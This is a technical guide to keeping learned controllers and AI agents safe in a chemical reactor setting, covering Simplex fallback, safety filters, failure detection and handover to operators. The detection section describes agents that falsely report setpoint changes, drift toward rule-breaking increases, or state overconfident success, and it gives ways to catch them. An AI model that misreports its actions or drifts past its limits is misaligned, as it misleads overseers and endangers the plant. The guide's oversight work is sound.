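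For the reactor, the backup can be the PID controller with a fixed setpoint of 80 °C. It runs continuously in the PLC so that it can take over immediately, and the decision module is a few lines of code beside it. The module does not have to identify what is wrong with the learned controller, which is useful because testing cannot anticipate every fault. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same reason for adding Simplex to testing and verification.

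### The last moment to switch

Suppose a change in the valve takes two minutes to affect the vessel, and the decision module checks the temperature once a minute. In the worst case, the learned controller has shut the valve and the reactor is warming by 2 °C a minute.

| Minutes | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 94 °C | The check passes |
| 1 | Just under 96 °C | The check fails and the backup opens the valve |
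| 3 | Just under 100 °C | The cooling takes effect |

The temperature can rise 2 °C before the next check and 4 °C during the cooling lag, so the switching point is:

100 − 2 × (1 + 2) = 94 °C

The backup takes over at or above 94 °C. Checking the temperature every second would raise the switching point only to about 96 °C, because the lag accounts for most of the temperature rise. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the switching point must drop to 93.5 °C.

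Basing the decision on how fast the temperature is rising is dangerous if the rule ignores what the learned controller might do next. Such a rule lets the controller keep working in a hot but steady reactor. Suppose the reactor is steady at 97 °C and the controller shuts the valve just after a check. Because of the lag, the temperature does not move for two minutes. It reaches 99 °C by the time a check detects the rise, and it would go on to 103 °C if the trip did not stop the reactor first.

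The same calculation shows when Simplex cannot work. For the feed that decomposes above 82 °C, the switching point would be 76 °C, below the normal operating temperature, so the backup would always be in control. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve partly open might solve this, though more frequent checks would not. If the stop limited the worst rise to 0.5 °C a minute, the switching point would be 80.5 °C, leaving the learned controller a little room above 80 °C.

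Temperature alone may also be a poor guide to safety. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) simulates a cooled reactor and describes its state by temperature and the concentration of unreacted material. The study calculates the largest set of states from which some control action can keep the reactor within its limits. Outside that set, no controller can keep it within them, even if the temperature is still acceptable. In the example reactor, 88 °C with a lot of unreacted feed could be worse than 93 °C with almost none.

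A particular backup can usually recover the plant from only part of that set. The states from which it returns the plant to normal are called its region of attraction, and engineers can safely use only the part they have verified. If their estimate is overcautious, the decision module interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots with a system that calculates the region for the current conditions and chooses among several backups. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitation.

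The reactor could have a second backup that opens the cooling valve and also closes the feed. If this immediately halved the heating rate, the temperature would rise only 2 °C during the lag, and the learned controller could keep control up to 96 °C. The plant would lose some production each time it used this backup. Engineers would also have to test whether the heating rate halves immediately, because material already in the vessel keeps reacting.

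### Switching back

The decision module can return control to the learned controller once the plant is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If it does so as soon as the temperature drops below 94 °C, the learned controller may shut the valve again and force another switch. The valve would then open and shut every few minutes, which wears it out and disturbs the reaction.

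The usual remedies are a gap between the two switching temperatures, called hysteresis, and a minimum waiting time, called dwell time. For the reactor, the rules might be:

- Switch to the backup at 94 °C.
- Return control only after the temperature has stayed between 78 and 84 °C for 15 minutes.
- After the third switch to the backup in 24 hours, keep the backup in charge until an engineer resets the system.

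The temperature takes at least five minutes to rise from 84 °C to 94 °C, so a full cycle lasts at least 20 minutes. The limit of three switches matters because cooling the reactor does not correct the learned controller. If an unusual feed caused the error, it will probably recur while that feed is in the vessel. The transfer of control also has to be smooth, so that the valve does not jump.

Giving the learned controller some information from the backup can also reduce switching. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, that does this to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. The backup should not depend on information from the learned controller, or an error could disable both.

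### Correcting the valve position

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the valve. It passes safe actions unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. One common type uses a control barrier function, which measures the distance to a limit. For the reactor's trip, this can be:

h = 100 − T

The reactor is within its limit as long as *h* is not negative. The barrier condition restricts how fast this margin may shrink:

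dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Since *h* falls as fast as the temperature rises, dh/dt = −dT/dt. Substituting this and reversing the signs gives:

dT/dt ≤ α(100 − T)

The permitted temperature rise gets smaller near the limit and reaches zero at 100 °C. The general version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, replaces the constant α with a function of *h*.

To apply the condition, the filter needs a model of how the valve affects the temperature. Suppose the reactor warms by 2 °C a minute with the valve shut and cools by 2 °C a minute with it fully open. With *v* as the valve opening from 0 to 1, and ignoring the lag for now:

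dT/dt = 2 − 4v

With α = 0.1 per minute, the limits are:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise | Smallest permitted valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 2 °C a minute | 0% |
| 90 °C | 1 °C a minute | 25% |
| 95 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 37.5% |
| 100 °C | 0 °C a minute | 50% |

If the learned controller proposes a 20% opening at 95 °C, the filter sends 37.5% to the valve, but it would pass a proposal of 60% unchanged. The filter chooses the opening v that minimises (v − v_proposed)² while satisfying the barrier condition. With one valve this takes a single comparison, so the filter can run in every scan.

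Suppose the learned controller keeps trying to shut the valve from 80 °C onwards. Without the filter, the reactor trips after 10 minutes. With it, the temperature follows:

T = 100 − 20e^(−0.1t)

The reactor reaches 90 °C after 7 minutes, 95 °C after 14 and 99 °C after 30, but never 100 °C. The filter has prevented the trip, but the reactor is far above 83 °C, the temperature at which the by-product exceeds its limit, and any small disturbance will now trip it. Engineers should therefore set the filter's limit at the highest temperature they would accept for long operation, which is 83 °C on ordinary feed. They should also count the filter's corrections, because a controller that needs correcting for ten minutes without a break is probably faulty, and the backup should then take over.

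Making the smallest change to the controller's output has another drawback. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) describes how this kind of correction can shrink a robot's movement towards an obstacle to nothing, so that the robot stalls when it could have gone around. Jäger and colleagues also note that safety filters can introduce chattering, a rapid fluctuation in the output. At a plant, this would wear the valve.

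The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.5, it permits a rise of 2 °C a minute up to 96 °C and only then begins to restrict the controller. This would be fine if the cooling responded at once, but with a two-minute lag the temperature can reach 100 °C before the first correction has any effect. One solution is to subtract the largest possible rise during the lag from the margin:

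permitted rise = α(96 − T)

With α back at 0.1, this allows the temperature to rise by 1.6 °C a minute at 80 °C. Above 96 °C, it requires the valve to open far enough to cool the reactor. The lag therefore restricts the controller somewhat even in normal operation. With the limit at 83 °C, the same deduction would keep the reactor at or below 79 °C, so a limit that close to normal operation needs a filter that predicts the effect of each valve movement.

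### Looking ahead before accepting an action

A predictive safety filter accepts a proposed action only if the plant can still continue safely afterwards. It uses a model to predict the action's effect, then searches for later actions that keep the plant within its limits until the plant reaches a state known to be safe. If the filter finds such a plan, it accepts the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it applies the closest action to the one proposed that has a safe continuation. If the search fails or takes too long, the filter can follow the plan stored at the previous step.

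Suppose the reactor is steady at 95 °C and the learned controller issues a command to shut the valve. The filter checks once a minute, and its recovery plan is to open the valve fully. It also tracks valve movements that have not yet taken effect because of the two-minute lag.

| Minute | Temperature now | Rise already on its way | Peak if the valve is shut for one more minute | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
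| 0 | 95 °C | 0 °C | 97 °C | Accept |
| 1 | 95 °C | 2 °C | 99 °C | Accept |
| 2 | 95 °C | 4 °C | 101 °C | Refuse and open the valve |

The temperature peaks at 99 °C. A filter that checked only the current temperature would have detected nothing unusual at minute 2. The simple Simplex rule would have removed the learned controller at 94 °C, before these events began, because it always allows for the worst possible rise. The predictive filter lets the controller work closer to the limit, but it needs a more detailed model.

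That dependence is hard to remove. *Risk-Triggered Search* points out that both barrier and predictive filters work from known or identified equations of the system's behaviour. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning the check itself, in a form that can still be verified mathematically. On benchmark tasks, the filter intervened less than the methods it was compared with and needed much less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. The proof does not yet extend to uncertain systems and the filter has not been tried on real equipment, so it is not ready for a plant.

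For the example reactor, the Simplex switch is the better starting point. Operators can understand its rule, and it has almost no effect on operation with ordinary feed because the switching point is 14 °C above the normal operating temperature. A filter is worthwhile when a plant earns more by running close to a limit.

### What the guarantees assume

A proof that the reactor stays below 100 °C is about the equations that model the reactor, so it applies to the real vessel only while several assumptions hold.

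One assumption behind the barrier filter is that its model is correct. Suppose deposits on the cooling jacket reduce its effect by a quarter, so the true equation is dT/dt = 2 − 3v. At 100 °C, the filter still accepts a half-open valve, and the temperature passes the limit at 0.5 °C a minute. Opening the valve fully would lower the temperature by 1 °C a minute, but the filter does not require this because its model is outdated. Using a pessimistic cooling figure helps, as it does in the command checker's simulations. Designers can also test the filter on a simulated plant that differs from its model. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) includes such a test, with a simulated reactor whose true parameters differ from the controller's estimates.

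Even a correct filter needs enough actuator authority, meaning the valve must be able to produce the required effect. If deposits reduce the cooling by 60%, the reactor warms by 0.4 °C a minute even with the valve fully open. Above 96 °C, no valve position satisfies the barrier condition, and the PID backup cannot recover the reactor either. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes barrier functions as easy to use and identifies the main difficulty as finding one that remains valid with limited actuators. The valve position needed to hold 80 °C gives an early warning, because it rises from 50% with a clean jacket to 67% after a quarter of the cooling is lost. The plant could disconnect the learned controller when this position reaches 60%, well before the cooling runs out.

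Disturbances also have to stay within the range that engineers assumed. If a new feed heats the reactor by 3 °C a minute, the temperature can rise 9 °C after the last safe check. The switching point should then be 91 °C, and a switch left at 94 °C would not prevent a trip. Engineers have to recalculate the switching point whenever they approve a feed, as they do for the default setpoint.

Finally, the measurements have to be accurate. If the thermometer reads 4 °C low, the switch acts at a true temperature of 98 °C, and the vessel can reach almost 104 °C while the display stays below 100 °C. Only a trip with its own thermometer would still act at 100 °C.

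The method fails if the designer chooses the wrong limit, even when all these assumptions hold. For example, *h* = 100 − T is well above zero at 70 °C, even if the reactor is accumulating unreacted feed. Both simulated reactor studies therefore limit concentration as well as temperature. Unless the plant builds the filters and switches to the safety standard, they are part of the ordinary control system, and a designer cannot claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk for them, even with a mathematical proof.

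### A learned controller at a chemical plant

No published study appears to report how often one of these formally designed filters failed to keep a working process plant within its limits, or how much the filter reduced production. Most of the process examples are simulated reactors. The best-documented real deployment, by the Japanese control supplier Yokogawa, relied on more conventional safeguards.

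The plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. Conventional controllers had not managed this well. The company deliberately made no changes to the loops that conventional controllers already handled well.

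Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned on a simulator. Engineers then tested it on past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and on live data (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller operated the valves directly only after this period.

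Rule-based limits constrained the AI controller's outputs, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop the controller at any time, and the companies had planned responses to malfunctions. The published accounts do not appear to give the values of the limits or how often the controller reached them. They also describe no verified backup of the kind Simplex requires. Stopping the AI presumably meant that operators went back to adjusting the valves themselves. That is workable on a column where they did so every 15 minutes, but it would be too slow at the example reactor.

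From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls some nervous operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller kept the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the staff hoped to reach 2%.

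The plant officially adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it had worked through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. This comparison covers only the steam needed to maintain the liquid level, and it does not show how the controller would compare with a better conventional one. According to an ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global, the controller had been in use for more than four years by 2026 without problems related to the model.

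This is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a chemical plant for years, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If takeovers occur at random, 35 days without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 12 days. Four years without a model-related problem is consistent with a rate as high as one every 16 months. The 35-day run also provides little evidence about the fallback, because nobody had to use it.

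The companies' accounts differ on how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement states that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns or use "model" differently, but a designer should not assume from the announcement that a learned controller will keep working after plant modifications without retraining.

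Yokogawa has since applied the algorithm to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers jointly run a unit that removes acid gases. The company introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers used the simulator to test how the controllers behaved near their operating limits, but neither account gives the results.

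Learned control is becoming a standard product. Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions on 19 November 2026, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news report, the learned controller runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops. This could remove a network connection that might fail. But if the backup and the decision module also run in that station, a designer has to show that a fault in the AI function cannot stop them.

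The new version can also estimate concentrations from temperatures, pressures and flows. These estimates could help detect a build-up of unreacted feed, which a thermometer cannot measure, but a safety filter that used them would depend on the accuracy of a second trained model.

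## Detecting failure and handing over control

A switch that trips at 94 °C protects the reactor from a learned controller that overheats it, but does nothing if the controller malfunctions at 82 °C or if an agent spends a day reporting changes it never made. An AI component rarely signals its own failure, so failures have to be detected through timers, logs and measurements outside it.

| Signal | Reactor example | What it misses |
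|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The agent's software stops sending its regular signal | A running program that writes wrong values |
| Data age | The temperature reading is four minutes old | A fresh reading that is wrong |
| Reported and logged actions | The agent reports a change to 81 °C, but the log contains no such command | An accurate report of a bad command |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The valve position does not fit the water temperature | A wrong decision in ordinary conditions |
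| Disagreement between models | Two models propose 79 °C and 84 °C | Models that make the same mistake |
| Predicted and measured response | The valve is further open than a plant model predicts | A wrong setpoint that the plant follows exactly |

### Heartbeats, data age and logs

A program resets its watchdog by sending a regular signal called a heartbeat. Here the watchdog is a timer in the PLC that triggers the fallback when it runs out. For a learned controller that moves the valve every five seconds, a 15-second countdown allows three missed cycles, during which the reactor can warm by at most 0.5 °C. Because the timer runs in the PLC, it triggers the fallback whether the server crashes or the network cable is cut.

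A heartbeat shows only that the program is running. Often a separate part of the software sends it, so it can continue while the call to the language model has been stuck for an hour. Designers can avoid this by having the PLC issue a new number at each review, which the agent's software must return with a decision, even if the decision is to leave the setpoint alone. A missing number then means that no decision arrived, but this check does not test whether a decision is good.

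Checks on data age compare each reading's timestamp with the clock. The PLC should create the timestamp, because a gateway that has lost contact with the PLC may keep passing on the last temperature with a new time attached. If the PLC also increases a counter in every scan, a counter that stops changing reveals this fault. The age of a laboratory result should be measured from when the sample was taken. Sensors can also get stuck on one value. A working thermometer's readings usually fluctuate by a few hundredths of a degree, so 30 identical readings in a row justify a call to a technician.

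These simple checks are useful because statistical methods are poor at finding delays. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a learned controller for a simulated spacecraft landing. When the controller received old observations, the detector that best separated faulty from normal moments raised its alarm an average of 323 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. A timestamp check would have found the delay almost immediately.

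The false reports described earlier can be detected by comparing the agent's reports with the logs. The agent should list its actions in a fixed format, such as setpoint, value and time, so that a script can match each entry with the command checker's log and the value in the PLC. The script should also look for logged commands that are missing from the agent's list. A script cannot reliably check free text such as "cooling has improved", which is a reason to generate the operator's screen from the log.

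### Unfamiliar conditions

A learned controller is most reliable in conditions that resemble its training data. One way to measure the resemblance is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of quantities that normally move together. For two quantities, it is:

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here *a* and *b* are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between them. At the reactor, warmer cooling water normally requires a wider valve opening. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. If the water temperature and the valve opening are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, *d* is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the water temperature is 1.5 standard deviations below average but the valve opening is 1.5 above, *d* is 6.7. Range checks would pass both readings, because each is ordinary by itself.

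How well detectors of this kind work depends greatly on the type of fault. Researchers usually rate them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a detector that used statistics from a moving window scored at least 0.998 on noisy readings, missing readings and broken correlations, and raised the alarm within about one step. For gradual drift, the best detector scored 0.87 and took 326 steps on average to raise the alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs, and a lower one would have triggered the alarm sooner but caused more false alarms.

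These results come from one simulated task, and no detector was best for every fault. A plant may need only a simple detector. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses just two statistics, an average and a measure of similarity to the training data. It matched or beat more complex detectors on standard tests with about a six-hundredth of the computation.

For the reactor's agent, the software can detect some unfamiliar conditions without statistics. If the feed is not on the list engineers have approved for the agent, the software can refuse to start a review. Otherwise, an unfamiliar reading is usually a reason to hold the setpoint and call someone, since the AI may still be performing well.

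### Predicted and measured response

A residual is the difference between what a plant model predicts and what the instruments measure. The choice of measurement affects which faults the residual reveals. When deposits weaken the cooling, for example, the temperature residual stays near zero and the fault appears in the valve position. An agent or controller may then be relying on outdated information about the plant, even though every temperature on the screen looks right.

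Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. Their recommended method predicts each next state from the current state and the controller's action, compares the prediction error with the normal error at that point in the run, and averages the result over 20 steps. They had expected a second model that predicted backwards in time to improve detection. The version with both models had the highest AUROC in the test, 0.96, but the second model brought no measurable benefit.

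Even that detector would tire operators if each flagged score raised an alarm. With the threshold set to catch 95% of faulty moments, it also flagged about 13% of normal ones, which would mean 184 false alarms a day at one score a minute. But a plant doesn't need to catch every minute of a fault that lasts for hours, so it can set a stricter threshold or accumulate evidence over time.

The study also showed that testing a detector on batches can give misleading results. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none, because their scores changed naturally during each run. The reactor's software should therefore compare the fortieth minute of a batch with the fortieth minute of normal batches, rather than with the warm-up of the same batch.

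Residuals cannot reveal a wrong setpoint that the plant follows correctly. If the agent wrongly writes a setpoint of 84 °C and the reactor behaves exactly as predicted at that temperature, the residual is zero. A large residual also does not identify the cause, which might be the AI, the cooling jacket, a sensor or the plant model.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, finds small shifts that persist. The software first converts each residual to *z*, the number of standard deviations from its normal average. It then keeps a running total:

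Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Subtracting the allowance *k* from each sample keeps ordinary noise from building up, and the total *S* never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. A second total detects shifts in the other direction in the same way.

Suppose the model predicts a valve opening of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and *k* is 0.5. Readings of 53%, 51% and 54% give *z* values of 1.5, 0.5 and 2.0. The total goes from 0 to 1.0, stays at 1.0 and then rises to 2.5. If the valve opening averages 52%, one standard deviation above the prediction, each sample adds 0.5 on average, so the total passes a threshold of 5 after about ten samples. In the reactor's cooling equation, that shift corresponds to losing about 4% of the cooling.

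The *XCHART Statement* chapter of SAS's statistical software manual gives average figures for a detector that monitors both directions. The last row in the table below uses an approximation from *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides by Bourazas (2026). All four rows use an allowance of 0.5.

| Threshold | Samples to find a shift of 1 standard deviation | Samples to find a shift of 0.5 | Samples between false alarms | False alarms at one sample a minute |
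|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 27 | 168 | 9 a day |
| 5 | 10.4 | 38 | 465 | 3 a day |
| 6 | 12.4 | 51 | 1,277 | 1 a day |
| 8 | 16 | 84 | about 9,600 | 1 a week |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection of the larger shift by about six minutes but cuts false alarms from three a day to one a week. For most purposes at the reactor, the reduction in false alarms is worth the delay. At a threshold of 5, monitoring for shifts in only one direction halves the false alarms to one in 931 samples.

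Sampling less often helps with slow faults. Deposits build up over weeks, so one sample an hour is enough. With a threshold of 5, the software would then detect the shift in about ten hours and give a false alarm about every 19 days.

The figures assume independent samples, but readings taken a minute apart are seldom independent. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive samples reduces the average interval between false alarms from 200 samples to 38. A similar reduction would raise three false alarms a day to about 16. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from the previous one and monitor only the prediction errors.

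A CUSUM also needs a stable normal average. In the spacecraft benchmark, it had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and was not the best detector even for gradual drift. It is probably better suited to a reactor held at 80 °C than to a landing, where the readings keep changing.

The same method can monitor an agent's decisions for goal drift. Suppose a script normally finds rule-breaking setpoint increases in 1.5% of reviews, and engineers want to detect a rise to 12%. Bourazas's formula for counts gives an allowance of about 2.5 violations a day. With 48 reviews a day, a healthy agent averages 0.7 violations, so the total stays near zero. A drifting agent averages almost six, so the total grows by more than three a day and passes a threshold of 5 in about two days. This is fast enough to catch a lasting change in behaviour, but the command checker's limits still have to stop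 a rapid series of increases.

### Stated confidence and agreement

Recent evidence suggests that an agent's stated confidence only weakly predicts its errors, which would make a drop in confidence an unreliable trigger for handing over control of the plant.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on difficult questions. When asked to predict a person's age at death to within a year, models stated 34% confidence, but the true probability was about 10%. On the easiest questions they were underconfident. An agent is therefore likely to be most overconfident in unusual situations, when a plant most needs a warning.

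Agents that carry out long tasks do worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and had a second copy of each model review the finished work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
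| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Engineers can correct the average prediction with a statistical adjustment, which almost eliminated the gap between predicted and actual success rates for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the adjustment does not change which tasks get the higher scores, so plant staff would know that about a third of the results were good without knowing which ones. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and may have improved the ranking of tasks for two of the models.

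A drop in confidence during a task was no more useful for detecting failure. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made AI agents overconfident. An agent that has just retrieved a batch sheet might therefore state high confidence even if the sheet is for the wrong feed.

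Training can make a model's stated confidence a better signal of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. On recorded runs in three text-based environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, so much of the model's apparent ability to predict failure may have come from how far the run had progressed. After Hathidara removed that effect, the trained model still scored 0.63–0.81, so training did improve its predictions.

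In live tests, the trained model was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. The reactor's agent repeats one task 48 times a day, so it needs the second ability.

Run length can distort tests of other failure detectors too. In a set of simulated robot tasks, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that counting steps identified failures perfectly, because successful runs stopped early and failed ones continued to the limit. When the comparison covered only the first five planning steps, four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63. Anyone evaluating a supplier's failure detector should ask how early in a run it works.

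Disagreement between models has a similar weakness as a sign of failure. For learned controllers, engineers can train several predictors on different samples of the same data and measure how far their outputs differ. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, with thresholds set to catch 95% of faulty moments, this method also flagged an average of 64% of normal moments, compared with 38% for the best method based on prediction errors. Kaddour and colleagues asked three language models to predict whether a task would succeed before work on it began. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

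For the reactor, low confidence or disagreement can be a reason to hold the setpoint and ask an operator, but no command should skip a check because confidence or agreement is high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but users cannot treat them as probabilities without recalibration.

### Handing over the valve

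When a signal justifies a handover, the software should first revoke the AI's write access. Otherwise, the AI could override the fallback. Queued commands can cause the same problem, so the checker should number each period of AI control and reject any command with an old number.

The next step depends on the AI's role. The reactor's agent writes only setpoints, and the PID controller that moves the valve keeps running. If a learned controller has been driving the valve, a backup PID controller has to take over, and its first output should match the valve's present position. Leaving aside the term for how fast the error is changing, the software sets the accumulated part of the PID formula to:

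K₂ ∫ e dt = present valve opening − K₁ · e

Suppose *K₁* is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree. The reactor is at 82 °C, 2 °C above the backup's setpoint, and the valve is 40% open. The present error contributes 10%, so the accumulated part should start at 30%. If it still held 50% from an earlier period, the valve would jump to 60% and chill the reactor.

The accumulated part can be much further from the right value if the backup has been running without controlling the valve. Suppose the accumulated part was at 50% and the learned controller then held the reactor at 78 °C for two hours. The backup registers an error of −2 °C throughout, so with *K₂* at 0.5 percentage points per degree per minute, its accumulated part falls by 120 points, to −70%. After the handover, the backup would keep the valve shut for about six and a half minutes, until the reactor reached 91 °C.

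Control engineers call this integral windup. To prevent it, the PLC can recalculate the accumulated part in every scan while the backup is on standby, so that the backup's output always matches the valve's actual position. The backup should also stop accumulating error when the valve is fully open or fully shut.

A smooth transfer, in which the backup starts from the valve's current position, is the wrong choice in an emergency. If the learned controller has shut the valve when the reactor reaches the 94 °C switching point, the backup would start at 0%, and the valve would be less than a fifth open a minute later. The switching point was calculated for a valve that opens fully at once. An urgent handover should therefore open the valve completely, then match positions when the temperature is falling and the PID controller takes over.

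If the setpoint is 85 °C but the reactor is only at 83 °C, the gradual return to the default should start at 83 °C, because starting at 85 °C would make the controller heat the vessel first. With the 82 °C feed in the vessel, the default should instead take effect immediately, since a temporary chill is less dangerous than more time above the feed's limit.

### Letting the AI back in

A returning heartbeat is not enough to restore the AI's access, because a crash and restart may leave the original fault in place. For the reactor's agent, reasonable conditions would be:

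- An engineer has found the cause, or has restricted the agent to conditions where the fault did not occur.
- The temperature is steady and all readings are current.
- The agent starts a new session with its original instructions.
- For its first 16 reviews, the checker records the agent's proposals but does not carry them out.
- An operator restores access.

The trial period mainly catches obvious faults. After sixteen good proposals in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), so passing the trial is not a substitute for finding the cause of the failure.

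Keeping a working agent disconnected costs money. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, 20 fault scenarios without an agent cost $399,000 compared with normal operation, under the benchmark's assumed prices. With three of the four language models, agents whose commands went through validation recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of this. A detector that often raises false alarms should therefore trigger a mild response, such as blocking setpoint increases, and the agent should be disconnected only on stronger evidence.

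### Google's data centres

An early example of many of these precautions comes from Google's data centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted energy use and temperatures for different actions, and the system chose the best action within its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked that action against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

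If the AI controlling the cooling violated a constraint, control automatically moved to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the rules that had previously run the cooling. The system also estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. These calculated estimates are different from a percentage that a language model writes about its own answer.

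Gamble and Gao reported that energy savings rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, even though the designers had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range. They did not report how often the fallback took over or whether a transfer ever went wrong. Their account is therefore a useful list of design features but weak evidence of how well each one works.

The approach has since reached process plants. The learned controllers that Yokogawa installed at ENEOS and Aramco also began with simulation or supervised use and kept conventional safety functions. By 2025, CISA and its partner agencies were recommending several of the same features for industrial AI in general, including thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The published accounts still lack a record of handovers, with their causes and results.

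### When an operator takes over

An operator may need longer to take over from an agent than the 20 to 30 minutes needed to respond to a safety alarm, because the operator did not make the recent changes. The agent makes 16 reviews in an eight-hour shift, and the reason for the current setpoint may lie in any of them. The automatic fallback should therefore stabilise the plant first and give the operator time to understand it.

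The handover screen can shorten that work by showing what triggered the handover, which controller now controls the valve, every setpoint change since the shift began, and what will happen if nobody acts. As with approval requests, these facts should come from the PLC and the logs, not from the agent.

Alarms can make the operator's task harder. CISA's guidance warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. A single failure can also set off several genuine alarms. If a server running the agents for ten reactors crashes, and each reactor raises separate alarms for the heartbeat, the data age, the missing decision and the switch to the fallback, the operator receives 40 alarms. The software should combine these into one message and keep separate only the alarms about each reactor's physical state.

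In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) argues that operations staff should set alarm thresholds, because software suppliers and IT departments do not know the consequences of a false or missed alarm on a particular line. This is the opinion of an executive at an industrial software company and has no test results behind it, but it fits the reactor. An engineer there knows that a cautious hold at 80 °C does little harm, but that a hold with the wrong feed may be dangerous.

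Operators also lack practice in taking over control. If the agent fails three times a year and five teams share the shifts, each team will face a real handover less than once a year on average. CISA notes that regular involvement in decisions helps maintain the skills operators need in an emergency. Approving setpoints gives little practice in choosing them, so each team should regularly work shifts without the agent. Each team should also rehearse sudden handovers on a simulator.

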